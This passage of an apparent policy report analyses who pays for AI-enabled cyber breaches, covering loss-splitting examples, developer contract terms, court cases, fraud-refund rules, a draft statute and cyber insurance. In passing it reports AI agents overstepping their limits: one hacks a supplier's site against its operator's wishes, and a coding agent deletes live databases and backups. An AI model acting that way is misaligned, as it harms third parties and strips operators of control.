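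A simpler case, again with illustrative figures, involves only a firm and a developer. A breach would cost $10 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, so the expected yearly loss is $500,000. The firm can buy a control for $80,000 a year that cuts the risk to 2%. The developer can buy one for $40,000 that cuts it to 3%. If both act, the risk falls to 1%.

| Who pays for a breach | Who buys a control | Cost of controls | Expected loss | Total yearly cost |
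|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, always | Firm | $80,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| The developer, however careless the firm was | Developer | $40,000 | $300,000 | $340,000 |
| Whoever failed to take due care, otherwise the firm | Both | $120,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |

If one party had to bear the whole loss, it should be the firm, because the developer's control is cheaper but leaves a larger expected loss. The last rule does better than putting the whole loss on either party because neither can rely on the other to pay. A careful firm can recover from a careless developer, so a developer that skipped its $40,000 control would face an expected bill of $200,000. The firm would bear any loss that a careful developer fails to prevent, so it buys its control too.

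Strict liability can do equally well if the developer escapes payment when the firm was careless. The firm buys its control to protect its claim, and the developer buys its own to reduce what it will have to pay. The total is again $220,000, but the developer bears the remaining $100,000 of expected loss. Who bears that loss may also affect how much risky business each side does, because a developer that bears it has a reason to limit risky services and a firm that bears it has a reason to keep less data. Ramakrishnan illustrates the standard argument with a truck driver who takes a longer, prettier route to the grocery store. A court would not call the detour careless, but a driver who had to pay for every accident would consider whether the view was worth the extra risk.

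The advantage of requiring care from both depends heavily on three assumptions. One is that the controls work well together. Once the firm has its control, the developer's $40,000 is worth spending only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. If both controls stop mostly the same attacks and the combined risk is 1.8%, the total rises to $300,000, and it would be cheaper overall for only the firm to act.

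The second assumption is that claimants can prove causation. With a careful firm, the developer's control would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, so it would prevent exactly half the breaches, which is not enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard. On those statistics alone, a developer that skipped the control would never have to pay and would have no legal reason to buy it. The approach in *Zuchowicz* would restore the incentive, because the breach is the kind of accident that the missing control was meant to prevent.

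The third assumption is that a careless developer pays for all the harm it could have prevented. Suppose the jury also assigns fault to the attacker, and splits it between him and the developer five to one, as in the first example. Under several liability, the developer would pay one sixth of the loss. Its expected cost of skipping the control would then be about $33,000, less than the $40,000 price of the control. The control is worth buying only if the developer expects to pay at least 20% of the loss. It would buy the control if it expected a verdict like the amusement park's 92%, but not if it expected one like the motel's 2%.

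Real costs would also change the answer. A developer's monitoring protects every firm that its customers might attack, so the cost per firm could be a few dollars rather than $40,000, which strengthens the case for making developers act. But tighter safeguards also block honest programmers, which the example doesn't count. Attackers may also switch to another model or another victim, in which case a control that saves one firm money may save society much less.

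### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts who should address the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the autonomous incidents of 2026, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated seven types of actor on a five-point scale for the risks they knew well.

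For most of the 24 risks, the experts rated developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as highly or primarily responsible. They rated users and people affected by AI as moderately responsible at most, although they considered these groups the most vulnerable. Companies that deploy AI, roughly the operators in this report, fell in between. Experts who put developers first typically argued that everyone else depends on developers' design choices, so one safeguard can prevent many kinds of harm.

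These ratings are weak evidence about how to divide a loss. The experts judged who should address a risk, using one score that combined obligation, ability and causal influence, and a party well placed to prevent harm isn't necessarily the one that should pay after every breach. Cyberattacks shared a category with all kinds of weapons, and only 84 of the 272 experts reported expertise in that category. The list of actors had no separate entry for a breached firm with poor security, so the study cannot show whether the experts would have given such a firm the 25% in the example.

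At least one participant disagreed with the majority about cyberattacks, putting deployers first and general-purpose developers second, because deployers hold the access keys, run the networks and respond to incidents. The researchers describe such disagreement as largely a matter of values that more data would not settle, since it depends on how much weight people give to direct and remote causes.

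## Contracts and fixed loss-sharing rules

Companies that deal with each other can decide by contract how to divide a loss. For example, the contract between a developer and an operator that pays for access to a hosted model can override the percentages a court would choose.

A contract binds only the companies that agree to it. The logistics company's agent broke into the website of a supplier that never accepted the developer's terms, so a cap on liability in those terms cannot reduce what the developer owes the supplier. The supplier also cannot normally enforce the terms' ban on hacking, because courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit them, and commercial terms often rule that out.

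### What developers promise their customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell businesses access to their models on similar standard terms, though large customers can often negotiate better ones. The table compares the June 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's 2025 services agreement and Google Cloud's general terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
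| Cap on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities and fraud |
| Claims the developer covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers for the developer | Those over its inputs or its breach of the usage rules | Those over its content, its own applications or its breach of the usage rules | Those over its materials or its breach of the usage rules |

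All three companies forbid customers from breaking into other people's systems and can suspend those who do. They promise to protect the data customers send them, and they leave customers responsible for their own accounts and access keys. If a thief steals a customer's key and uses it for a month of attacks, the customer therefore starts from a weak position under the contract.

The caps are very low compared with the cost of a breach. Suppose the accountancy practice whose agent reads invoices pays a developer $60,000 a year, and a flaw in the developer's product exposes the tax files of the practice's clients. If the practice spends $4 million on the response, a cap of 12 months' fees lets it recover at most $60,000, or 1.5%. The terms also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. In August 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found this exclusion in OpenAI's agreement,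 where it protects customers as well as OpenAI.

An *indemnity* is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Developers offer indemnities mainly to reassure customers who fear copyright lawsuits. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, extend the company's indemnity to claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights, unless the customer knew or should have known of the infringement. None of these standard indemnities covers a customer whose agent breaks into someone else's network.

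The customer's indemnity may well protect the developer in that case. If a jury found the developer 20% responsible for a supplier's $2 million loss and the operator 80%, each would pay its share, but the developer could then claim its $400,000 from the operator, which would end up paying the full $2 million. The operator could object that it never "used" the service to hack anyone, because the agent acted against the operator's wishes. That argument is weaker under OpenAI's wording, which also covers claims about the customer's own applications. The indemnity is worth little if the operator is bankrupt.

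Judges will not enforce every liability cap. California's supreme court confirmed in 2025 that a company cannot use a contract to limit damages for injuries it inflicts wilfully. In England, a cap in a company's standard terms must be reasonable. These restrictions on caps rarely help an operator whose supplier was merely careless.

### When customers sue their suppliers

A lawsuit over conventional IT services shows how customers try to get past a liability cap. In 2023 hackers crippled Clorox after phoning its help desk, which the contractor Cognizant ran. Clorox alleges that the caller asked for login details and that Cognizant "handed the credentials right over". Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for limited help-desk work and that it did not manage Clorox's security, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

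Clorox's 2013 contract with Cognizant capped damages and excluded indirect losses, with exceptions for gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care) and for duties concerning data. Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit proceed. The court also refused to strike the demand for about $380 million. The law firm Hunton stresses in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the judge treated resetting passwords and login checks as critical security work rather than routine administration.

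An AI agent that resets passwords does the same work as the help desk in *Clorox*. If it gave a stranger an employee's login, the injured firm would cite that case to argue that the operator had been grossly negligent in letting the agent reset passwords without an identity check. The firm would still need a contract with a similar exception, and Hunton notes that market terms have partly changed since 2013.

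The other suit arose from a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta says CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with a narrowed fraud claim, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the company to win or to have damages limited to "single-digit millions of dollars", while Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million.

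Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes the ruling as a defeat for Delta, partly because the contract may cap any damages Delta wins. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Georgia judges can dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain that no claim is possible, so the ruling is weak evidence that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. The parties were still exchanging evidence in June 2026, according to CrowdStrike's quarterly filing.

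Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, did worse. A trial judge held that federal airline law blocked their claims, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

CrowdStrike's expenses show that litigation can be expensive even with a cap. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* and the June filing together record about $196 million in expenses from the incident up to April 2026, after expected insurance payments. The company described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and fully insured, so little of that total went to the customers who settled.

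The best argument for liability caps is that one supplier may serve thousands of firms. After Delaware's supreme court revived a claim in 2026 over breach costs at the software company Blackbaud's customers, a specialist quoted by Law360 feared that suppliers would have to insure every client's losses. A model developer has the same problem on a larger scale. But a developer whose liability is capped at a year's fees has almost no financial reason to prevent harm to its customers, beyond the fear of losing them.

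### Four rules for splitting a criminal's theft

Payment companies have long dealt with thieves who disappear and leave two innocent parties with the loss. Several of their rules set in advance how those parties divide it.

| Rule | Trigger | Who pays | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4A, United States | A thief sends a payment order in a business's name | The bank, unless it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the business had agreed to | The business recovers if it proves that the thief did not get in through its staff, its systems or a source it controlled |
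| Scam refunds, UK, since October 2024 | A fraudster tricks a consumer, very small business or small charity into making a domestic bank transfer | The sending firm refunds the customer, and the receiving firm repays it half | Grossly negligent customers, unless they are vulnerable; claims after 13 months; losses above £85,000 |
| Shared Responsibility Framework, Singapore, since December 2024 | A thief uses login details that a consumer typed into a fake website | The bank if it missed a listed duty, then the phone company if it missed one, then the consumer | Payments that the victim authorised, and theft by malicious software |
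| Chip liability shift, US card networks, since October 2015 | A criminal uses a counterfeit card in a shop | The shop's bank if only the card had a chip, which usually passes the cost to the shop; otherwise the card issuer | Online purchases, and fuel pumps until 2021 |

*Article 4A* is part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted. Under it, a judge rather than a jury decides whether a bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, its size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks use.

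In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves with a stolen login tried to send $588,851 from a Maine builder's account over several days. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406. Its software had scored the transfers as highly suspicious, but nobody acted on the scores. The bank also asked security questions for almost every payment, which gave any keylogging malware on the builder's computers frequent chances to capture the answers. A federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable, and the bank later settled.

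*Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014) had the opposite outcome. Thieves sent $440,000 from a Missouri company's account to Cyprus. The bank had offered a control that required two employees to approve each payment, and the company had twice declined it in writing. The appeals court left the company with the loss. An AI operator that switched off an approval step its developer had offered would be in much the same position as the company. A developer that left its monitors' alerts unread would resemble Patco's bank.

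Nobody seems to publish figures on how losses divide under Article 4A, so its effect on prevention is unknown. Its largest gap is that if a criminal tricks an employee into sending money, the payment is authorised and the business bears the loss. The FBI counted about $2.8 billion in reported losses from business e-mail fraud in 2024, much of it of this kind.

Britain's rule covers consumers in that situation. If a fraudster persuades a woman to send him £10,000, her bank can deduct an excess of up to £100 and must normally refund the remaining £9,900 within five business days. The firm that held the fraudster's account then owes her bank half of that, £4,950. These payments are due even if neither firm was careless. Britain's payments regulator reported that firms returned 88% of eligible losses in the rule's first nine months, compared with about two thirds of scam losses under the earlier,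 mostly voluntary arrangements, though the two figures cover different sets of payments.

The effect on fraud itself is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although critics had feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The amount stolen rose by 12%, and criminals may have been concentrating on larger thefts. Both totals include scams outside the rule.

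Singapore's framework gives much clearer instructions. Banks must impose a 12-hour delay on risky activity after someone sets up a new digital security token, send instant alerts and let customers freeze their own accounts. Since June 2025 they must also watch for accounts being rapidly emptied. Phone companies must filter scam texts. A bank that has missed a duty pays first and in full, even if the phone company also missed one. If both met their duties, the consumer gets nothing under the framework. Singapore's police recorded a 12.6% fall in scam losses, to S$456 million, in the first half of 2025. The framework explains little of that fall, because most of the losses came from authorised payments, which it excludes.

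The chip rule has the best evidence of changed behaviour. It is purely contractual: card networks can write a rule that every bank in the network must accept, and the banks pass it on to shops. US shops had been slow to buy chip readers because the card issuer usually paid for counterfeit fraud. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

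Thieves then moved online. Federal Reserve figures show that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud rose by about $400 million. Some of the growth in online fraud would have happened anyway because people were shopping online more. An AI rule that covered only some models could similarly push attackers towards the others.

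### A draft rule for AI-enabled breaches

With a fixed rule, nobody would need to estimate how much the model helped the attacker or argue about the economic loss rule, which are the slowest questions in a lawsuit. Only a statute could impose such a rule on parties that have no contract with each other, because no network like Visa's connects a hospital with the developer whose model a thief used.

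The rule would apply when an intruder, or an agent acting on its own, used an identified AI system to enter a firm's computers. The breached firm would first compensate its downstream victims, as the sending bank does in Britain, and then seek repayment from the model developer and the agent operator. The rule would cover response costs and fixed payments to the people whose data the intruder took, up to a cap of perhaps $5 million per breach. Courts would still handle larger losses. Each party could avoid liability by proving that it had met its own list of duties.

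| Party | What it must prove to escape the loss |
|---|---|
| Breached firm | It required strong logins, installed critical updates by the deadline, reported the breach on time and kept its records |
| Operator | Its agent could reach only what the task needed, a person had to approve actions that were hard to undo, and someone saw and answered alerts |
| Developer | It vetted users of its riskiest abilities, reviewed flagged accounts within a fixed time, warned targets it knew about and searched its logs when the breached firm asked |

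Parties that missed a duty would share the loss equally. If a breach cost $3 million and both the developer and the operator had missed a duty, each would pay $1.5 million. If only the developer had, it would pay all $3 million. That could be harsh on a developer that reviewed a flagged account one day late, so it should also owe nothing if it proves that the thief had finished before the review deadline. Causation would still have to be decided on that one question, but the developer would bear the burden of proof because it holds the logs.

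The hardest case is a breach in which every party met its duties. Singapore's rule leaves the loss with the consumer, which in a hospital breach would mean patients who could have done nothing to protect the database. The draft rule would leave it with the breached firm, which chose to hold the data and can insure against the loss. A British-style equal split would give developers and operators a reason to do more than their listed duties require, but would also charge them for thefts they could not reasonably have stopped.

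Any list of duties also becomes outdated. The court in *Patco* applied a flexible standard that judges could apply to new methods of theft, whereas a duty to install updates within a month could be obsolete before a legislature amended it. A regulator could reduce this problem by revising the list every year. But courts would still have to interpret words such as "hard to undo", so the rule would make disputes shorter, though some would remain.

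### Unknown, open and multiple models

A bank transfer records where the money went, so the British sending firm always knows whom to bill. A breached firm often has no record of which model the attacker used. No developer could then be charged under the draft rule, and the firm would bear the loss unless it could name a careless operator. In many breaches, the result would be close to what happens now.

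When a breached firm cannot tell whose model the attackers used, a clearing house could ask every large developer of hosted models to search its logs for the firm's domain name and internet addresses. Attackers who direct a model at a target often have to give it that information. The search would miss attackers who only asked for general-purpose code, and someone would have to protect innocent customers, such as security testers, whose requests also matched. Alternatively, all developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue. This would compensate more firms, but a careful developer would pay the same rate as a careless one.

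Investigators may identify the developer of an open-weight model, but that developer could never have met duties that depend on monitoring its users. If the rule charged it for every failure, publishing a capable model would become almost uninsurable. If the rule exempted it, thieves would have reason to switch to downloaded models, much as card thieves moved online, and hosted developers would have reason to complain. A middle course would give open-weight developers a separate list of duties covering pre-release tests and otherwise leave the loss with whoever suffered it. This would acknowledge the rule's limits, but firms robbed with such models would be no better off.

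The rule works better when an attacker uses several hosted models. Suppose a thief used one model to find a weakness, a second to write the code and a third to sort the stolen files. Only developers that had missed a duty would pay, in equal shares, whereas a court applying ordinary causation would have to determine what each model contributed. However, the draft rule would need to set a minimum contribution, so that a developer whose model only translated the ransom note did not pay as much as one whose model wrote the attack code. The parties would therefore still have some disputes over contribution.

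### Who pays for prevention

None of these rules covers the cost of defending against future attacks, and by late 2026 banks were complaining about that cost. A Financial Times report of 6 December, relayed by other outlets, made the complaint prominent. PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) quotes the best-known line, from Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, who compared paying AI companies for protection to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists".

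The Financial Times attributed the remark to people familiar with a private event in November, so it is second-hand. *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a fuller Chinese-language account of the report, adds that two other heads of large banks anonymously expressed similar resentment. One chief executive said that his bank had moved to cheaper models for almost everything except fixing the weaknesses that the leading laboratories' models had exposed. An adviser to large US banks said that AI creates a problem and technology companies then charge to solve it.

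The Chinese account cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that banks worldwide could pay $25 billion to overhaul their systems in a hurry, against about $12 billion for an orderly overhaul. The estimate comes from the Chinese outlet's own earlier coverage, not the Financial Times, and appears to concern mainly the replacement of encryption that quantum computers could break. Banks would have had to pay much of the $25 billion eventually, so the extra $13 billion for haste is a better measure of what faster discoveries might cost them, though it does not separate AI from other causes.

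Dimon is also a customer with unusual advantages, since JPMorgan, an original Glasswing partner, had Mythos months before most banks. In May he appeared on stage with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a new partner of the company (Lichtenberg, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*, 2026). He also urged big banks to work together to repair the open-source software they all use, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*, and later defended restrictions on who could use the model. Regulators also add to the spending. FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’* reported that the European Central Bank told eurozone banks in July to prepare plans for defending against AI attacks by the end of October.

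Amodei answered that Anthropic had taken steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", including holding back Mythos so that defenders could start work. The company had also offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free usage. The arson comparison is unfair because the flaws were in the banks' software before any model found them, but it is fairer about timing. A flaw that might have stayed hidden for ten years becomes urgent once a model can find it in an afternoon, and the developer that sells the model does not pay for the emergency repairs.

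A bank cannot use negligence law to recover what it spends on defenses, because a claim requires a loss and a court would treat the spending as part of the ordinary precautions the bank owes its customers. Developers could voluntarily cover some of the cost by giving defenders early access at a discount, or a legislature could charge developers a levy and spend it on repairing shared software. A levy would help small banks and clinics most, because they depend on the same open-source code as JPMorgan but have no comparable partnership with an AI laboratory.

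## Cyber insurance and its security requirements

A breached firm that recovers nothing from the thief, the developer or the operator may still have insurance. A cyber policy usually covers the firm's own response costs and lost income, the cost of defending and settling claims by downstream victims, and sometimes a ransom. Lost income is commonly the largest part of a claim, according to Claims Journal. The journal also cites an estimate by the reinsurer Munich Re that the worldwide cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025 and will reach about $28 billion by 2030.

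FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in May that cyber insurance covers only a small fraction of losses, partly because no federal law requires firms to buy it and few firms require it of their business partners. Insurers still affect who pays for a breach, because they set security conditions before selling a policy and can sue whoever caused the loss after paying a claim.

### Applying for cover

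An insurer learns about a firm mainly from a form that a senior manager signs. Many insurers also scan the firm's websites and servers from outside. The table lists the controls insurers now commonly expect.

| Control | What it does | What the firm typically has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (MFA) | Makes a stolen password useless without a second proof of identity | It covers e-mail, remote access and administrators' accounts |
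| Endpoint detection | Watches computers for suspicious behaviour and can disconnect one | It runs on every server, and someone answers alerts at night |
| Tested backups | Let the firm restore its files without paying a ransom | It keeps copies off the main network and has practised restoring them |
| Limits on privileged accounts | Stop an intruder with an ordinary login from taking over the network | Few people have administrator rights, and they use separate accounts for them |
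| Patching | Closes known flaws | It installs critical updates within a set number of days |

Insurers tightened their security requirements after heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021. Marsh, an insurance broker, found that US cyber insurance prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130% higher than a year before, and many insurers refused to cover firms without multi-factor authentication (MFA). Prices began to fall in 2023 as insurers competed for customers again.

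Lower premiums give a firm some reason to improve its security, but often too little. Suppose the firm whose $60,000 control cuts its yearly chance of a $5 million breach from 4% to 1% has a policy that pays the first $1 million of any breach. The control reduces the insurer's expected claims from $40,000 a year to $10,000. If the insurer sets premiums so that expected claims are 60% of them, the premium falls from about $67,000 to $17,000. The $50,000 saving is less than the cost of the control, but the control is still worth buying because it also cuts the firm's expected uninsured loss by $120,000 a year.

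If the firm instead had $5 million of cover from an insurer that charged the same price with or without the control, it would save nothing by buying the control. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. An insurer can solve it more directly by refusing to sell a policy without the control than by offering a discount, provided it checks that the control is in place.

A 2019 study of policies filed with state regulators, by Sasha Romanosky of RAND and three colleagues, found that many insurers charged a flat rate or set prices by the firm's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers used firms' answers about their security in pricing.

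### Travelers v. International Control Services

In 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees, bought a $1 million cyber policy from Travelers. In its application, signed by the chief executive, ICS allegedly stated that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA) to protect access to its systems. Ransomware hit ICS that May, apparently for the second time in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall, not on its server, according to Browne Jacobson, another law firm.

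Travelers denied the claim and on 6 July asked a federal court to cancel the policy, arguing that it would never have issued it had it known the truth (Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022)). The companies then jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, which it did on 30 August. Because ICS agreed, no judge had to decide how to read the question about MFA or how much the answer mattered, and the National Law Review describes the case as limited to its facts.

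The agreed terms also affected outsiders, since they provided that "no insurance coverage shall be available to any person or entity" (Insurance Journal, 2022). If the thieves had taken employees' data, the employees would have lost their most likely source of compensation because of an answer on the application that they had never seen. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, a law firm's note, treats the case as an example of insurers checking an application closely only after a large claim.

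English law treats honest mistakes less severely. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer that would have charged a higher premium had it known the truth can reduce the claim in proportion. If it charged £10,000 but would have charged £16,000, it pays 62.5%, or £500,000 of an £800,000 claim. It can cancel the policy only if it would have refused the business altogether or if the firm misled it deliberately or recklessly.

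### Whether the controls prevent claims

The best-known comparison of security controls with claims, published by Marsh in 2023, matched US and Canadian organisations' answers to Marsh's security questionnaires with its records of their cyber claims. Organisations that had *hardened* their systems, meaning they had set every server and program to a secure standard configuration, were about a sixth as likely to suffer an incident as those that had not. Organisations that installed updates for serious flaws within seven days were half as likely to suffer one, but only 24% did so.

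MFA performed less well than its place at the top of insurers' lists suggests. Organisations that used it everywhere were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, which is like reducing a yearly risk of 7% to 5%. A Microsoft study of its own customers' accounts, also from 2023, found that MFA reduced the risk of account takeover by more than 99%. Both results can be true because an attacker whom MFA keeps out of one account can still get in through an unpatched server or a supplier.

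These ratios probably overstate what each control does. A firm that hardens every server is likely to be well run in other ways, and Marsh could not separate the effect of hardening from that of good management. Marsh also relied on firms' descriptions of themselves, which may be as unreliable as the one in the ICS application. Coalition, a cyber insurer, scans its customers' systems itself, which avoids that problem. It reported that in 2023 customers whose remote desktop service was visible from the internet were 2.5 times as likely to make a claim. This is also only a correlation, and both companies sell the cover that their findings promote.

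The evidence also predates the recent increase in how quickly attackers exploit flaws. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly ten hours in 2026 (reported in Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). A firm that installs updates within seven days could therefore be exposed for more than six days after attacks begin.

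### Insurers as private regulators

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had done little to improve security. Many people had expected them to have an effect like that of fire insurers, who helped make buildings safer by requiring sprinklers and inspections. According to Allen's summary of the study, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements that they enforced inconsistently, and arguably financed the criminals by routinely paying ransoms.

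Part of the problem is that insurers lack good information. In interviews with people in the industry, Schwarcz, Wolff and the researcher Daniel Woods found that lawyers often discourage forensic investigators from writing full reports because they fear claimants will obtain them, as happened after the Capital One breach. Insurers then pay for an investigation without learning which control would have prevented the loss.

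The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, is more hopeful about AI. It argues that insurers gain from safety because lower risk lets them cut premiums and win customers, and because they save money on every loss prevented after they sell a policy. This holds for insurers that keep their customers for many years, but cyber policies usually last only one year. A firm that improves its security with one insurer's help may then switch to a cheaper rival, which benefits from the lower risk.

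### Insurers' lists in court

No US court appears to have treated insurers' requirements as the measure of reasonable care, but they could still be useful evidence of it. The trial judge in *Dittman* thought there were no generally accepted standards of data security, and an expert witness could now reply that most insurers demand much the same controls. The requirements are also relevant to the Hand formula, because they suggest that companies with money at stake think these controls are worth their cost.

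A claimant could make even better use of the firm's own insurance application. A hospital that told its insurer it used MFA everywhere, but did not, can hardly say that it had never considered the precaution. Federal rules of evidence forbid using the fact that a defendant had insurance to prove that it was careless, but a judge may admit such evidence for another purpose, perhaps to show what the firm knew. A firm that met every requirement would show the insurer's list to the jury in its defense, though under Judge Hand's tugboat ruling, meeting the requirements would not by itself prove that the firm had been careful.

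Insurers' lists of security requirements are an imperfect standard for protecting downstream victims, because insurers write them to reduce their own payouts. Tested backups can save an insurer from paying for weeks of lost income and a ransom, but they don't help a patient whose records a thief has already copied. Deleting old records would protect that patient, but insurers seldom require it.

### Suing in the policyholder's place

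Subrogation, in which an insurer takes over a breached firm's legal rights, is the most practical way to shift the firm's loss to a developer or operator, because an insurer has lawyers, claims data and a reason to recover its money. But the insurer's claim has the same weaknesses as the firm's own.

| Obstacle | Effect on the insurer |
|---|---|
| Waiver | The firm agreed in a supplier's contract that its insurer would not sue, and many policies allow this before a loss |
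| Liability cap | The insurer can recover no more than the firm could, which under developers' standard terms is usually a year's fees |
| No contract with the company that failed | The economic loss rule may bar the claim, and other routes are narrow |
| Causation | The insurer must prove that the supplier's failure led to the costs it paid |
| Firm's own fault | The supplier can blame the policyholder and reduce the award |
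| Same insurer on both sides | An insurer generally cannot sue its own policyholder over a risk it covers |

Contract obstacles defeated an insurer's attempt to recover breach losses from a technology supplier in *Axis Insurance Company v. Barracuda Networks, Inc* (2025). Zoll, a medical device company, bought e-mail services from Fusion, which relied on Barracuda's technology. A 2018 breach at Barracuda exposed Zoll's patients' data, and Zoll paid to settle their claims. Axis, Fusion's insurer, took over Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda. The First Circuit rejected Zoll's claim because Zoll had hired Fusion, not Barracuda, so Massachusetts law did not let it recover its loss from Barracuda. Fusion did have a contract with Barracuda, but its claim failed because it had not put a required limit on Barracuda's liability into its own agreement with Zoll.

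The same could happen with AI. A hospital that buys an appointment agent from a software company has no contract with the developer of the model inside it. If the software company forgot to pass on the developer's terms, the hospital's insurer may have no claim against the developer.

Insurers did better against Blackbaud because its customers had direct contracts with it. After a 2020 ransomware attack, the company gave its clients a "toolkit" for investigating the breach themselves. Four insurers reimbursed 97 schools and charities, then sued together for breach of contract. Two of the insurers paid more than $2.1 million, or about $22,000 a client. In February 2026, Delaware's supreme court let the insurers plead the claims as a group. Blackbaud can still ask the court to strike out losses that its contracts cap or exclude (Insurance Journal, 2026).

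The grouping of claims may matter more than the rest of the decision, since no insurer would litigate over $22,000. Law360's *Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals a New Era for Cyberinsurance* explains that insurers had rarely used subrogation in cyber cases because each victim's systems and costs differ, which let defendants argue that every claim needed its own proof. A 2026 Claims Journal article by two insurance defence lawyers attributes the difference between the Barracuda and Blackbaud rulings to whether a contract existed.

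Two suits by a subsidiary of the insurer Chubb concern security failures more directly. The first, against the file-transfer company Accellion, settled in December 2022. Accellion had argued that the breached law firm never updated its contact details for emergency alerts, according to HeplerBroom's *Cyber Insurance Subrogation Claims*. In September 2025, the subsidiary sued the cloud supplier Congruity 360 and the security company Trustwave after paying more than $500,000 for a ransomware attack on CoWorx, a staffing company. The suit alleges that Congruity 360 never set up MFA for CoWorx despite a clear contractual duty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025).

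No insurer appears to have sued an AI developer or an agent operator over an intrusion. Most could not identify the model used, and those that could would be the first to test whether its developer owed a duty to third parties. An insurer may cover several victims of the same attacker, which gives it an advantage over a single hospital. If it found the same methods in 20 claims, it could ask a developer about all of them at once and spread the cost of a lawsuit across them.

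### What policies now include and exclude

Many losses involving AI fall under policies that do not mention it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares this *silent* cover to the older policies under which insurers unexpectedly had to pay for hacking a decade ago. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites an industry report's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The start-up that led the report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells explicit AI cover and so benefits from concern about silent exposure.

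General liability insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and says state regulators approved over 80% of requests. The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a firm might lose cover for an injured patient's lawsuit because the patient's lawyer alleged that the hackers used a chatbot. These exclusions affect few data thefts, since general liability policies already mostly excluded those.

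In August 2026, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies, but cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. QBE's head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", so a conventional incident made worse by AI remains covered. Some executives were discussing exclusions for a single model failure that affects many firms, and for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed.

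A cyber policy's trigger wording matters most for AI agents, because insurers wrote it with an intruder in mind. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, used a valid key with too many permissions to delete the live databases and their backups in nine seconds. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case to show how a loss without an attacker may fall outside a policy. Salangsang, who co-founded Truscott, adds that a firm with $5 million of cover may have only $500,000 for AI claims.

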